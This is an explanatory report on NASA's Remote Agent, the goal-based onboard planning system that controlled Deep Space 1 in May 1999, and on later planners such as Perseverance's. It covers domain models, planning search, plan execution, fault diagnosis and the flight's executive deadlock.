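# NASA's Remote Agent and later onboard planners: what explicit goals contributed and what failed

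## What does it mean to command a spacecraft by goals?

In goal-based commanding, people on Earth state the results they want and software on board the spacecraft works out the commands to produce them. The standard method is the command sequence, a list of commands with fixed times that engineers write and check on Earth and the spacecraft carries out in order. NASA tested goal-based commanding in deep space in May 1999, when the Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence system built by engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, took control of the probe Deep Space 1. Onboard planning has since become routine. According to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), a more limited planner entered primary operations on the Perseverance rover on Mars on 5 October 2023.

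### How a command sequence works

A science mission starts from a mission plan, which divides time and instruments among competing investigations. Engineers then turn the plan into a sequence of dozens or hundreds of commands. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes this process as it stood shortly before Deep Space 1 flew. A command may be as small as opening a valve or as large as turning the main antenna towards Earth. Engineers often run the sequence on a testbed, a ground computer that simulates the spacecraft, and revise it if they dislike the predicted behaviour. They also check that it obeys the flight rules, operating restrictions such as "take no pictures while thrusting". Engineers send the sequence by radio during a scheduled contact. An onboard program releases each command at its set time, and engineers later compare the returned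 measurements with their prediction.

All this depends on the prediction being good. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and the wait for the next contact is often much longer. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) compares how long one full round of commanding takes with how quickly the spacecraft or its surroundings can change. A schedule fixed in advance becomes risky when commanding is slower than those changes. Even a slow rover has this problem, because nobody can tell how loose the ground is, and so how much time and energy a drive will take, until the wheels are on it.

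Operators add margin to their plans in case work takes longer than predicted. In *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2016) studied three science campaigns by the Curiosity rover. Its operators added spare time to each block of activity, then reserved more time for cleaning up in case the work exceeded the spare time too. If the work finished as predicted, the rover waited. Unused energy and unproductive waking time would have supported an estimated 72, 62 and 70 more hours of activity, in campaigns of 19, 24 and 24 sols (a sol is a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes). Margin accounts for only part of those hours, and an onboard scheduler would not have recovered all of them. The team also ran out of time to write and check commands for plans covering several sols, and after a drive it needed new pictures before scientists could choose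 their next targets.

When something breaks, onboard software called fault protection detects the dangerous condition and puts the spacecraft in a safe state. It can repair some faults by itself. For others, it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft in a safe mode, in which a minimum of hardware keeps it healthy for days or weeks while people on the ground work out what happened. The activities in the aborted sequence are lost, at least for the time being. The resulting delay can be much longer than the interruption. Dawn, for example, was a probe with an electric engine that had to thrust for long periods, and Amini and colleagues note that four days of missed thrust delayed its first planned orbit of the dwarf planet Ceres by 26 days.

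Engineers made exceptions for manoeuvres that could not wait. For the Cassini probe's entry into orbit around Saturn, they designed a special sequence that the flight software (the conventional onboard programs that run the hardware) could restart after an engine failure. Pell and colleagues point out that this solution fitted only one phase of one mission. Cassini could not generate a different sequence onboard.

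### The same work stated as a goal

Operators gave the Remote Agent two goals for its flight. One was to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, gives the other as "Thrust the IPS [ion propulsion system] engine for at most 12 hours".

To get the same result from a sequence, engineers would have to choose the hours of thrusting themselves. For each period, they would write timed commands to turn the probe to the right heading, bring the engine to standby, set the thrust level, switch the attitude control system to its thrusting mode, and return the engine to standby at the end. They would also have to check that no picture, turn or radio contact came at the wrong time. The goal contains none of these details, so onboard software has to supply them.

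Commanding a spacecraft by goals relies partly on a domain model, a declarative description of what the spacecraft can do and which constraints bind its activities. Deep Space 1's model specified that thrusting requires a steady heading and that the engine must be in standby immediately before and after. A planner is software that chooses or schedules activities to satisfy the goals and constraints. In this example, it would schedule the thrusting, the turn to the required heading and the standby periods. The executive then carries out the plan by issuing commands, checking their results and reacting to failures.

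If a device fails and no repair works, the executive drops the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft in a standby state and requests a new plan. The planner builds it from the current condition of the hardware and the goals still outstanding. The difference between goals and a sequence matters most during this replanning, because a spacecraft with only a list of commands has nothing from which to build a new list. In the abstract of a 2008 paper, included in JPL's *Publications*, the JPL engineer Daniel Dvorak argues that sequencing leaves the objectives behind on the ground.

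The 12-hour goal also shows how much a short statement can leave out. An engine that never fired would literally satisfy "at most 12 hours." The planner obtained the required thrusting time and the thrust profile from the probe's navigation software. The goal also didn't include the reason for the 12-hour figure. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the project wanted only about 12 hours of thrusting so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July 1999.

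### Two definitions of a goal

Bernard and colleagues define a goal for the executive as a system state that must be maintained for a specified length of time. Their example is to keep device A on from time X to time Y. If the executive detects that the device has turned off during that period, it issues whatever commands are needed to turn it back on. A timed command to switch device A on, by contrast, is finished once it has been sent.

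The Mission Data System, a JPL project to build control software around explicit estimates of a spacecraft's condition, uses a more general definition. In JPL's *MDS Architecture*, a goal is a constraint on the history of state knowledge over an interval of time. The constraint applies to a state variable, which represents one changing property, such as a temperature. *Mission Planning and Execution Within the Mission Data System* (Barrett, Knight and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a transmitter that works only when warm. An operator asks for ten minutes of transmission. The software adds a goal to keep the temperature between 10 and 20 °C for those ten minutes, a preceding goal to bring it into that range, which may take 100 to 900 seconds, and goals to keep the heater on throughout.

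Both definitions attach the goal to a period, so software can keep checking whether it holds. The Mission Data System's version makes it easier to combine requests. The software can merge the first goal with a separate goal to keep the same temperature between 0 and 50 °C, but a range of 0 to 5 °C conflicts with the first goal, so the software has to try something else. "State knowledge" refers to the system's estimate, which can be wrong, so the software may count a goal as achieved while the real transmitter is too cold.

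A larger disagreement is over where safety rules belong. Mission Data System goals cover conditions to avoid as well as results to achieve, and *Toward a Standard for Goal-Based Operations* (Dvorak, Gersh and colleagues, 2006) likewise counts flight rules as part of the operator's intent. The Remote Agent's designers put flight rules in the domain model. A mistaken flight rule is therefore an error in the goals under the first scheme and an error in the model under the Remote Agent's. The Remote Agent's division is more useful for tracing faults because it separates what operators asked for on a given day from standing knowledge about the spacecraft. This report therefore uses "goal layer" to mean only the stored goals and the means of entering and editing them.

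Rabideau and Chien (2008) use "goal" even more loosely, for requests that have fixed times and together exceed the available resources, so that the onboard software only selects among them. A goal can be defined as a condition or result that the spacecraft must bring about or maintain over a period, stated without the commands for doing so. This definition covers both the Remote Agent and the Mission Data System and still distinguishes a goal from a command.

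### Six levels of autonomy

NASA's 2015 technology roadmap, quoted by Amini and colleagues, defines autonomy as a system's ability to achieve goals independently of external control. In practice, operators hand over some decisions and keep others. The Remote Agent team described six levels of this division, which can also be used to compare later spacecraft.

| Level | Work on the ground | Onboard planner | Onboard executive |
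|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare real-time commands | No role | No role |
| 2 | Prepare a command sequence | No role | Executes the sequence |
| 3 | Prepare a plan and send it to the executive as a script | No role | Executes the plan |
| 4 | Prepare a plan and send it to the planner as goals | Confirms the plan and passes it on | Executes the plan |
| 5 | Prepare a plan that includes some unexpanded goals | Completes the plan | Executes the plan |
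| 6 | Define goals | Prepares the plan | Executes the plan |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 gives the executive some room to absorb a delay, because a plan can specify a range of start and end times where a traditional sequence specifies clock times. Levels 3 and 4 involve the same work on the ground but run different software in flight. The Deep Space 1 team designed its experiment to begin at level 3, to build confidence, and then move to level 6.

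Pell and colleagues describe a design in which operators could choose the level for each activity by how much detail they supplied. They might specify the checkout after launch in detail, then specify almost nothing for three months of cruise except a stop every third day for navigation pictures. They could also insert a file of arbitrary commands into an otherwise autonomous plan. The planner had no information about the file's contents, so the people who wrote it had to prevent conflicts with other activities.

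The scale ranks only how planning work is divided. Software at a high level need not control the whole spacecraft, and the Remote Agent commanded only some of Deep Space 1's subsystems. The six levels apply to planning and execution across several subsystems. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (Agia, Casadesus Vila and colleagues, 2024) calls this system-level autonomy. The scale does not measure skill within a single subsystem, which the paper calls functional-level autonomy and illustrates with automatic landing on Mars.

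### Deriving activities and scheduling them

Some planners derive activities from goals. Given the goal of determining Deep Space 1's orbit, the Remote Agent's planner used its model to derive the activities this required, which were taking pictures of asteroids and turning the probe to point its camera at them, without an operator having listed either one.

A scheduler finds times for activities that people have already chosen. This is mainly what Perseverance's planner does. In *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software*, Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) compare an old-style master sequence with the file that replaced it. In the master sequence, remote science starts at 11:54:30, the drive at 13:12:34 and the pictures after the drive at 15:19:50. The new file gives remote science a window from 11:30 to 13:30 and an expected duration of 53 minutes, and requires the drive to start after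 remote science and the pictures to start after the drive. Each entry still refers to a sequence that people wrote, so people decide what the rover will do and, in detail, how it will do it, while the software decides when.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Scheduling can create new work, as when power runs short and a planner must require an instrument to be off. A scheduler may also insert supporting activities, such as heating a mechanism before use. But adding a heater to a drive that someone requested is different from working out that a drive is necessary. Perseverance's arrangement has no row of its own in the table above. Level 5 is the closest, since the ground supplies most of a plan and onboard software completes it, although the rover mostly fills in the timing. Any benefit it brings is mainly evidence for flexible schedules, and only partly for explicit goals.

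### What goals promised, and where faults can lie

In 2006, Dvorak, Gersh and colleagues argued that operators would find goals easier to read and verify than sequences, that checks on plans would become more rigorous and complete, and that the software could monitor results directly and respond to faults where they arose. They were advocating goals at a working group seeking a common standard, and they gave no measurements to support these claims.

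Operators may object that commanding by goals makes a spacecraft harder to predict. An operator who sends a sequence can say what the spacecraft should be doing at 14:05. Pell and colleagues concede that with a flexible plan, operators cannot predict the spacecraft's precise state even if they have a copy of the plan, and they call this a fundamental cultural change. Bernard and colleagues reply that conventional fault protection and attitude control also respond to current conditions, and that engineers predict their behaviour within bounds and gain confidence in them by testing. The first question about the record since 1999 is therefore what explicit goals contributed to verification and to operators' trust.

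The other question is what failed outside the goals. Between a request for 12 hours of thrust and a firing engine there are several layers, and each can go wrong in its own way:

- Goals: an operator enters 120 hours instead of 12.
- Model: the description of the spacecraft omits the rule against taking pictures while thrusting.
- Search: a valid plan exists, but the planner does not find it in the time available.
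- Executive: the plan is sound, but the program carrying it out stalls before shutting the engine down.
- Software platform: the operating system or the programming language's runtime behaves differently in flight than on the testbed.
- Interfaces: a message between the executive and the flight software goes missing or arrives in the wrong form.

Better-stated goals help directly with the first of these and may make errors in the model easier to spot, but they do little for the other four. The Remote Agent met all its flight objectives in May 1999, but its executive deadlocked within a day of taking control because tasks inside it were waiting for each other.

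## How did the Remote Agent turn goals into commands?

The Remote Agent consisted of four programs: the planner, the executive, a mission manager that held the goals, and Livingstone, a diagnosis program that inferred the hardware's state and proposed repairs. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report* that the system worked on top of the probe's existing flight software and replaced none of it. It commanded the ion engine, the camera, the attitude control system (which turns the probe and holds it steady) and a few power switches. All messages between the Remote Agent and the flight software went through a single interface program. Outside the experiment, that program discarded any messages addressed to the Remote Agent, so the other flight programs could send them without checking whether it was running.

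One of the two flight goals, "Perform AutoNAV orbit determination (OD) activities for 1 hour every day", shows the whole process. AutoNAV, the probe's onboard navigation software, used pictures of asteroids with well-known orbits to triangulate the probe's position and check whether it was on course. The goal does not specify which asteroids to photograph, when, or where to point the camera.

### The mission profile

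The mission manager stored its goals in a list called the mission profile. Bernard and colleagues note that a profile could in principle hold every goal for a mission, so operators would never need to send another. But they expected operators to change it regularly, since the schedule of radio contacts with Earth, for example, can change from week to week. Operators edited the profile by sending commands, which together with the profile made up the Remote Agent's goal layer.

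Besides goals, the profile included the operations team's forecast of how much power the solar panels would produce. The planner relied on this forecast, so too high a figure could have led to a plan that the probe lacked the power to carry out.

*The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) lists the kinds of goal the planner had to handle. Some set a condition for the end of the plan, such as having the camera off. Others specified a total, such as the share of time the engine should spend thrusting. A default goal, which applied whenever no other goal did, was to keep the main antenna pointing at Earth in case of an emergency. Orbit determination was a periodic goal, which the planner had to expand into separate occasions.

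The mission manager gave the planner only the goals for the next planning horizon, typically several days. It combined them with the executive's report of the state the spacecraft would be in when the new plan began. Over a two-day horizon, the orbit determination goal became two one-hour periods that the planner had to schedule.

### Timelines, tokens and compatibilities

The planner's model divided the spacecraft into 18 state variables, each with its own timeline. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) defines a token as ⟨v, P(x), s, e⟩, where v is the state variable, P is the procedure to run, x is the procedure's parameters, and s and e are the start and end times, with s ≤ e. On the attitude timeline, for example, a token for turning from direction A to direction B might come before a token for pointing at B. A finished timeline has no gaps or overlapping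 tokens.

The Remote Agent used tokens to represent both actions, such as turning, and states, such as pointing steadily. Most earlier planners represented the two differently. Muscettola and colleagues justify using tokens for both by noting that the probe's thrusters may fire more often while it holds a very precise direction than during a turn, which can need only a burst at each end. The shared format let the planner schedule a condition such as "point at this asteroid" the same way it scheduled an activity, and let the executive monitor that condition.

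Seven of the 18 timelines held tasks for the executive. Six held goals, two tracked the health of devices, and the planner used the remaining three for its own bookkeeping. Operators and onboard programs such as AutoNAV could fill the goal timelines. Operators could also place a token directly on one of the executive's timelines. The planner then treated the token as a goal, checked it against the model and added any supporting activities it needed.

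A compatibility is a rule that specifies which other tokens must accompany a given type of token and how their times must relate. Deep Space 1's model had 48 of these rules, including 14 for the camera and 12 for propulsion. The thrusting rule printed by Bernard and colleagues has four clauses.

| Clause | Meaning | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Standby before | A standby token ends at the moment thrusting begins | The engine cannot go straight from off to thrusting |
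| Standby after | Another standby token begins at the moment thrusting ends | The engine cannot go straight from thrusting to off |
| Constant pointing throughout | A token for pointing along the thrust heading covers the whole of the thrusting | The probe has to finish turning before thrust starts and cannot turn away until it stops |
| 2,416 watts | Thrusting uses 2,416 watts for exactly as long as it lasts | The planner cannot schedule other activities that would push the total above the available power |

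The pointing clause uses the same heading variable as the thrusting token. If the navigation software requires thrust along heading B, only a token for pointing at B will satisfy the clause. That token has its own compatibility, which requires a turn ending at B immediately before it. The attitude control software gave the planner the turn's duration and checked that the turn was legal, which in this experiment meant that it kept the solar panels facing the Sun. A single thrusting token could therefore lead the planner to add standby periods before and after it, a period of steady pointing, and a turn.

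The printed rule is probably a simplification, because the executive's list of engine tokens also includes one for starting up and one for shutting down, and the rule doesn't allow either between standby and thrusting.

Muscettola and colleagues give a similar rule for taking a picture, from a preflight version of the model. The camera must be idle immediately before and after. It must be healthy and ready throughout, and the probe must point steadily at the target. The activity uses 140 watts, and a formula gives its length from the exposure time and camera settings.

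### How the planner searched

The planner began with a partial plan that contained the initial state of every timeline and the goals. It then looked for flaws, meaning anything missing or undecided, and resolved them one at a time. Jónsson and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- A floating token does not yet have a place on a timeline. The planner inserts it between two neighbouring tokens.
- An unsatisfied subgoal is a token that some compatibility requires. The planner either finds a suitable token already in the plan or adds one.
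- An open disjunction arises when a compatibility offers alternative sets of supporting tokens. The planner chooses one of the sets.
- An uninstantiated variable still has several possible values. The planner narrows them down.

Resolving one flaw often creates others. For orbit determination, the planner first had to extend the plan far enough to know when the pictures would be taken. It then queried AutoNAV, which returned a set of asteroids as floating tokens with timing constraints.

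Each asteroid required a camera activity, which required the spacecraft to turn to the asteroid and point steadily at it. The camera also had to be ready, and in the model it could become ready only by switching on. Once the pictures were complete, the default goal required a turn back towards Earth.

The planner could leave the exact time of each activity open. It represented each timing requirement as a minimum and maximum interval between two points in time, and after every change it recalculated which times were still possible. In an invented example, the hour for orbit determination runs from 10:00 to 11:00, a turn to an asteroid takes 12 minutes and the pictures take 20. The turn can then start at any time from 10:00 to 10:28, and the pictures from 10:12 to 10:40. A second asteroid with the same requirements would bring the total to 64 minutes, leaving no possible times, and the planner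 would have to undo something.

The planner searched by chronological backtracking, returning to the most recent choice and trying the next alternative. If the orbit determination period was too short for all the requested asteroids, it rejected those it could not fit in. The search rules scheduled AutoNAV's higher-priority requests first, so the rejected asteroids were normally the lowest-priority ones. The planner returned the first valid plan it found and did not look for a better one.

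Jónsson and colleagues prove that their general procedure can find a plan whenever one exists. On its own, the procedure could not produce the plans the experiment needed, so the developers added rules that told it which flaws to resolve first and which alternatives to try. The planner that flew did not have the same guarantee, because some of these rules excluded alternatives that might have included a valid plan.

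One rule set the order in which the planner tried to meet a requirement that a camera be ready. The planner first tried to add an activity that turned the camera on, in the earliest available gap. If that failed, it tried to use a turning-on activity already in the plan. As a last resort, it moved the requirement outside the planning horizon, which could work only if the camera was ready from the start. With rules like this, the planner produced a plan of 154 tokens after exploring 649 search nodes. A search with no wrong choices would have needed about 64% as many. In testing, however, some changes to the scenario left the planner unable to finish within its limits.

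### How the executive carried out a plan

In a finished plan, every parameter had a fixed value except the start and end times, which remained ranges. The executive chose the actual times while carrying out the plan. In the invented example, if the turn started at 10:05, the earliest start for the pictures would move from 10:12 to 10:17, and the latest would stay at 10:40.

The executive had to make these adjustments quickly because it could not distinguish events closer together than the time it took to process one. The planner therefore simplified the network of timing constraints before handing it over. This kept all the permitted schedules but reduced the calculation needed during execution.

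The tasks in a plan were still too general for the flight software. "Take navigation pictures" was one task, which the executive broke down into commands for individual snapshots while checking that the camera stayed on. To turn the spacecraft, the executive gave the attitude control system a new target. It broke down tasks by following procedures written in the Execution Support Language, a programming language the team had developed for it. A procedure could include several methods for achieving the same result, and the executive chose among them based on the spacecraft's state at the time.

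Bernard and colleagues give part of the procedure for thrusting. If the engine is in standby, the executive makes sure the relevant power supply is on, commands a thrust level, and waits for confirmation before switching attitude control to the mode used during thrusting. If the engine is already thrusting, the executive only changes the thrust level. The procedure fails if the engine is in any other state.

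The planner left these details to the executive partly because nobody could predict how long the engine would take to start producing thrust. Muscettola and colleagues write that, as a related precaution, the planner scheduled more thrusting periods than might be necessary. The executive tracked the total thrust and, once it was enough, skipped any remaining periods and the turns that went with them.

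While a task was running, the executive used property locks to protect the conditions the task depended on. If a task needed the camera on, the executive locked the property "camera switch" to "on". The executive also kept a database of the spacecraft's current state, which it updated from Livingstone's reports and other monitoring. If the database entry for the switch changed to "off", this produced an event. The executive checked the event against the locks, interrupted the tasks that relied on the switch and tried to turn the switch back on.

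The executive ran many such tasks concurrently, and they had to wait for one another's events and for shared resources. The deadlock in flight occurred because one section of this concurrent code lacked a necessary protection.

### How Livingstone diagnosed faults

A spacecraft has too few sensors to measure the state of every part directly, and sensors can fail, so Livingstone combined their readings with a record of the commands sent. Its model covered 57 components, including switches, valves, thrusters, sensors and the ion engine, and the connections between them. For each type of component, the model listed the possible modes and the possible transitions between them. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off or in an unknown mode.

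The model used categories instead of numbers, so monitoring software converted a measurement such as 0.3 amps into "non-zero" before passing it on. Categories made the model easier to write and less sensitive to design changes, because "less thrust than normal" means the same after engineers substitute a more powerful thruster. The drawback was that Livingstone could identify a failed thruster but could not calculate how well the probe would perform without it.

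For example, when the executive issued the command to switch on the camera before the asteroid pictures, Livingstone predicted that the switch would be on and that the switch and current sensors would give matching readings. If they did, Livingstone confirmed the result to the executive. If the switch sensor still read "off", the switch might not have moved, or the sensor might have been wrong. A current reading consistent with a working camera would suggest that the fault was in the sensor rather than the switch.

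Livingstone did this reasoning by searching for the most probable set of mode changes consistent with all the readings. When the readings ruled out a combination of modes, it skipped every larger set that contained that combination. This made the search fast enough to run while the executive waited for an answer. To find a repair, Livingstone used the same model and a similar search to find the commands with the lowest penalty that would restore the condition the executive needed. For example, resetting a device could have a lower penalty in the model than turning it off and on again.

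According to Bernard and colleagues, the search was certain to cover every diagnosis the model allowed. Muscettola and colleagues acknowledge that the fast logical method behind the search can miss valid conclusions in general, but argue that it was sufficient here because the spacecraft model contained few feedback loops, if any. Neither argument rules out a wrong diagnosis caused by an error in the model. The unknown mode let Livingstone report that a component had failed in a way nobody had described, but it could not correct a wrong description of how a component behaved.

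### Local repair and replanning

The Remote Agent responded to faults in two ways, depending on whether it could still complete the current task. Suppose that the camera failed to turn on for the asteroid pictures. The executive would first try a local repair:

1. Livingstone reports the most likely fault to the executive.
2. The executive requests a repair that will get the camera on.
3. Livingstone returns the first action, such as sending the command again or resetting a device.
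4. The executive carries it out, and Livingstone checks the new readings and supplies the next action if the repair needs one.
5. Once the camera is on, the executive continues with the pictures.

The task stays active throughout the repair, which does not involve the planner. This works only if the plan allows enough spare time for the task.

A repair could also interfere with another task. The mechanisms that tilted the engine and turned the solar panels shared one electronics board, so switching the board off and on to restore contact with the engine mechanism would temporarily cut off control of the panels. The executive therefore had to send Livingstone both the condition that needed restoring and the conditions that other tasks relied on.

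If no repair worked, Livingstone reported the camera as unusable and the executive dropped the whole plan, because later tasks might have depended on a working camera. While waiting for a new plan, the probe stayed in standby, which the flight software did not count as a fault. The executive reported the failed camera to the planner, and the mission manager supplied the goals again.

The picture-taking rule required a healthy camera, so the new plan could not include asteroid pictures while the camera was unusable. The thrusting rule had no such requirement, so the planner could drop the orbit determination goal and still schedule thrusting, as long as the navigation software could supply a thrust profile.

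To replan in standby, the probe had to stop its current activities until a new plan was ready. Muscettola and colleagues point out that a failure that forced this during a comet encounter would lose all the encounter's science, because the comet would be out of sight before the planner had finished. This was a strong reason to give tasks spare time and to try local repairs before replanning.

In normal operation the probe did not have to stop and wait for a new plan, because the executive continued with the old one while the planner worked, then moved on to the new one. Each plan included an activity for making the next plan, with its own timeline and conditions. In an example from Muscettola and colleagues, planning could begin only after AutoNAV had calculated a new orbit. The asteroid pictures were therefore needed for the next plan as well as the current goal.

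### Memory, processor time and planning speed

The flight computer ran at 25 MHz, according to Jónsson and colleagues. The Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory for all its programs. It used about 20% of the processor when only the executive and Livingstone were running, and 45% when the planner was running too. The real-time flight software needed the rest. The Remote Agent's priority was just below that of the conventional command sequencer.

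Under these conditions, generating a plan took 50 to 90 minutes. That was acceptable during cruise, when a plan covered many hours and the next could be prepared in advance, but far too slow for events that needed a response within minutes. Before the flight, Muscettola and colleagues had estimated that generating a week-long plan might take up to eight hours.

The Remote Agent sent an average of only 10 bits per second to Earth, which was enough to report each activity as it was carried out, Livingstone's current diagnosis of each device and the planner's progress.

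### What engineers could read

The two goals were short English phrases that any operator could check. The compatibilities took some training to read, but each stated a constraint in one place. Bernard and colleagues argue that mission engineers would find flight rules in this form much easier to understand and verify than those in conventional flight software, where constraints are mixed with the code that controls the hardware. Livingstone's component models could be drawn as diagrams of modes and transitions. *Remote Agent Demonstration*, by Dorais, Kurien and Rajan, describes a display that translated the messages between the programs into simplified English for people new to the system.

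Muscettola and colleagues wanted readable models because spacecraft engineers repeatedly asked them how anyone could be sure that the software would avoid unintended behaviour. They separated the model, which defined what was allowed, from the search rules, which helped the planner find a solution quickly. Engineers could then inspect the model without becoming experts in planning algorithms.

The separation was difficult to maintain. After the flight, Jónsson and colleagues reported that some parts of the model were logically correct but made the search far too slow, so the developers added variables to it purely to steer the planner. The limit on total thrusting time caused a similar problem, because each search rule could use only local information and so could not add up all the thrusting periods in a plan. The developers added a timeline to the model to keep a running total. With a limit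 of 100 units, three thrusting periods of 40, 40 and 20 would take the total from 0 to 40, then 80, then 100. An engineer reading the model would have had to work out that this timeline did not correspond to any device on the spacecraft.

The search rules were harder to follow. Jónsson and colleagues compare them to assembly language, low-level code close to a processor's own instructions, and describe writing them as painful and error-prone. A rule's effect depended on its priority relative to other rules and on the partial plan at that moment, so someone could read every rule and still not know whether the planner would finish in time.

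The executive's procedures contained knowledge that the planner's model lacked. For instance, only the thrusting procedure included the requirement to confirm thrust before changing the attitude control mode. The planner's compatibilities, the executive's procedure and Livingstone's list of modes each described the ion engine but left out different details, and engineers had to make sure that all three agreed.

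The Remote Agent ran on a Lisp runtime, which managed its memory and concurrent tasks, while the rest of the flight software was in C. Early on, the two languages' compilers arranged data in memory differently, which caused errors when programs exchanged messages. Lisp also switched between tasks using frequent interrupts, which the flight software's design prohibited, so the team had to change the switching method substantially. On the later testbeds, some operating-system functions that Lisp needed were missing or behaved differently. None of these problems could have been found by reading the goals or the models. They became harder to investigate as the testbeds grew more like the spacecraft, because engineers could see less of what the software was doing.

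## What happened when the Remote Agent flew Deep Space 1?

The Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1 twice in May 1999, for 29 hours starting on Monday 17 May and for about six hours on Friday 21 May. It made its own plans and dealt with all four faults that the team simulated. It also encountered two real software faults. On Tuesday morning its executive stopped issuing commands while the ion engine was running, and on Friday a message about the engine's state went missing.

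### Objectives and scenarios

Deep Space 1's mission was to test 12 new technologies, and the project required formal validation objectives for each. Nayak and colleagues list 13 objectives for the Remote Agent.

| Program | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Planner | Generate plans on board; reject low-priority goals that it cannot achieve; replan after a failure; generate back-to-back plans; let operators change the goals from the ground |
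| Executive | Accept low-level commands; start onboard planning; execute plans made on board and on the ground; recognise and respond to the failure of a plan; maintain required conditions despite failures |
| Livingstone | Confirm that commands have worked; detect, locate and repair failures using its model; let operators correct its record of the hardware's state |

In mid-1997 the team designed two scenarios that together covered all 13. The first lasted 12 hours and was meant to build the project's confidence. Engineers would make the plan on Earth, and the executive and Livingstone would carry it out without using the ion engine. The scenario included asteroid pictures, a simulated sensor failure and a low-level command to flip a switch. There was time to photograph only some asteroids, so the planner would have to reject the rest.

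The six-day second scenario added onboard planning and about four days of thrusting. While the first plan was running, operators would change the goals for the second half. The camera's power switch would then appear stuck on, which would force a new plan. Later the team would withdraw the fault and tell Livingstone that the switch was working again. The last plan included two more simulated faults: a loss of contact with a device on the data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed.

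In March 1999 the project added two constraints. The Remote Agent was not to switch the camera off after each use, because of possible thermal effects, and it was to thrust for no more than about 12 hours. The team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one. It put the thrust limit into the mission profile, but it enforced the camera constraint by leaving the simulated switch fault active throughout, so that the Remote Agent could never turn the camera off. The planner still scheduled a switch-off, and nothing in its goals indicated that the project had ruled this out.

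The team simulated faults by feeding the Remote Agent false readings. Bernard and colleagues note that the commands to the camera switch never went to the hardware, so this part of the experiment tested the software's reasoning but not its control of a real switch. The Remote Agent was still responsible for real failures in the devices it covered. The team set its response thresholds slightly lower than those of the probe's fault protection, so the Remote Agent had the first chance to act. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault itself.

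### 6 to 16 May: a shorter experiment

The project had set aside three weeks from 10 May for the experiment, enough to repeat it if something went wrong. On the evening of 6 May, while operators were sending the Remote Agent's files to the probe, fault protection detected a problem and put the probe in standby. Marc Rayman, the deputy mission manager, reported in his public diary of the flight, *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999), that a transmission had broken off just beforehand, but that nobody yet knew whether this had caused the problem. Operators had the probe back in its normal cruise configuration by the next afternoon. They then had to reinstall a flight software change that the Remote Agent needed, because the probe had deleted it on entering standby.

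The full recovery took about a week. The project also took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter in July, leaving only the week of 17 May. The project skipped the 12-hour scenario and went straight to the two-day one, so the Remote Agent started with onboard planning, without first carrying out a plan made on Earth.

### Monday, 17 May: two plans

At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, a message from Deep Space 1 confirmed that the two-day scenario had started. The probe was 120 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal took more than 13 minutes to get there and back.

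The planner soon began its first plan, and the team followed its progress on a graph of search depth against the number of search nodes visited. The graph is a straight diagonal line if the planner never has to backtrack, or undo a choice. If the search stays at the same depth for a long time, the planner is unlikely to finish within its limit. The planner backtracked much more in flight than it had on a testbed the day before, under what the team thought were identical conditions. The team had some anxious moments before the planner returned a correct plan.

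The team later found that the probe and the testbed held different versions of the file from which AutoNAV, the navigation software, took its asteroid goals, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem in flight than on the testbed. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with last-minute changes to its goals, which is reasonable, although it rests on one small change. The final rehearsal had also used the wrong inputs without anyone noticing. Reading the operators' two goals would not have exposed the mismatch, because neither names any asteroids.

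The simulated camera fault came next, and Rayman described it in an entry posted at 8:15 that evening. The Remote Agent commanded the camera to turn off, but the false readings showed it was still on. After several more attempts, the Remote Agent treated the switch as permanently stuck and gave up the plan. The planner then produced a second plan that left the camera on and allowed for the extra power it would use.

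Under this plan the probe made long turns to point its camera at the asteroids and took all the pictures. It could not communicate with Earth while it did this. It then turned to its thrust heading, prepared the ion engine and started it. Rayman wrote two days later that the experiment had met at least 70% of its objectives by this point.

### Tuesday, 18 May: the missing shutdown

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to shut down as planned. SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which carried JPL's status report, reports that the component that issued commands had stopped while some other parts of the software were still running. The probe was healthy.

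The Remote Agent's running reports to Earth helped the team quickly narrow down what had gone wrong. The team could see that the software was still active and had not aborted the plan, but that it had stopped executing the plan altogether rather than just failing to send one command. The ground display that tracked the plan's progress was less helpful, because it could not handle missing messages and gave some wrong readings during the experiment.

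Livingstone probably had no fault to report, because the engine was still doing what the executive's last command had told it to do.

Because the probe was safe, operators decided to avoid anything that might destroy evidence. They queried the state of the software through the executive's interface for low-level commands, which still worked, and some of the answers helped explain the fault. At 4:10 p.m. they sent a command that ended the run. By late afternoon the team had traced the stoppage to two tasks in the executive that were each waiting for the other.

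An appendix to Bernard and colleagues' report gives Wednesday evening as the end of the first run. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the status report and Rayman's diary both give Tuesday afternoon, which also fits JPL's later figure of 29 hours.

### Was the 12-hour thrust limit at risk?

The blocked executive could no longer enforce the limit. The mission profile included "at most 12 hours", and the plan included a return to standby, but only the executive could issue the commands to carry them out.

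Bernard and colleagues do not mention the limit at this point in their account of the flight, saying only that the probe was in no apparent danger. According to Rayman, the Remote Agent had issued a back-up command when it turned the engine on, and this command turned the engine off. It was probably the thrust timer in the executive's list of tasks, which was meant to stop the engine after a maximum time. The executive had issued the command hours earlier, so it took effect even though the executive had since stalled, as an entry in an ordinary command sequence would have.

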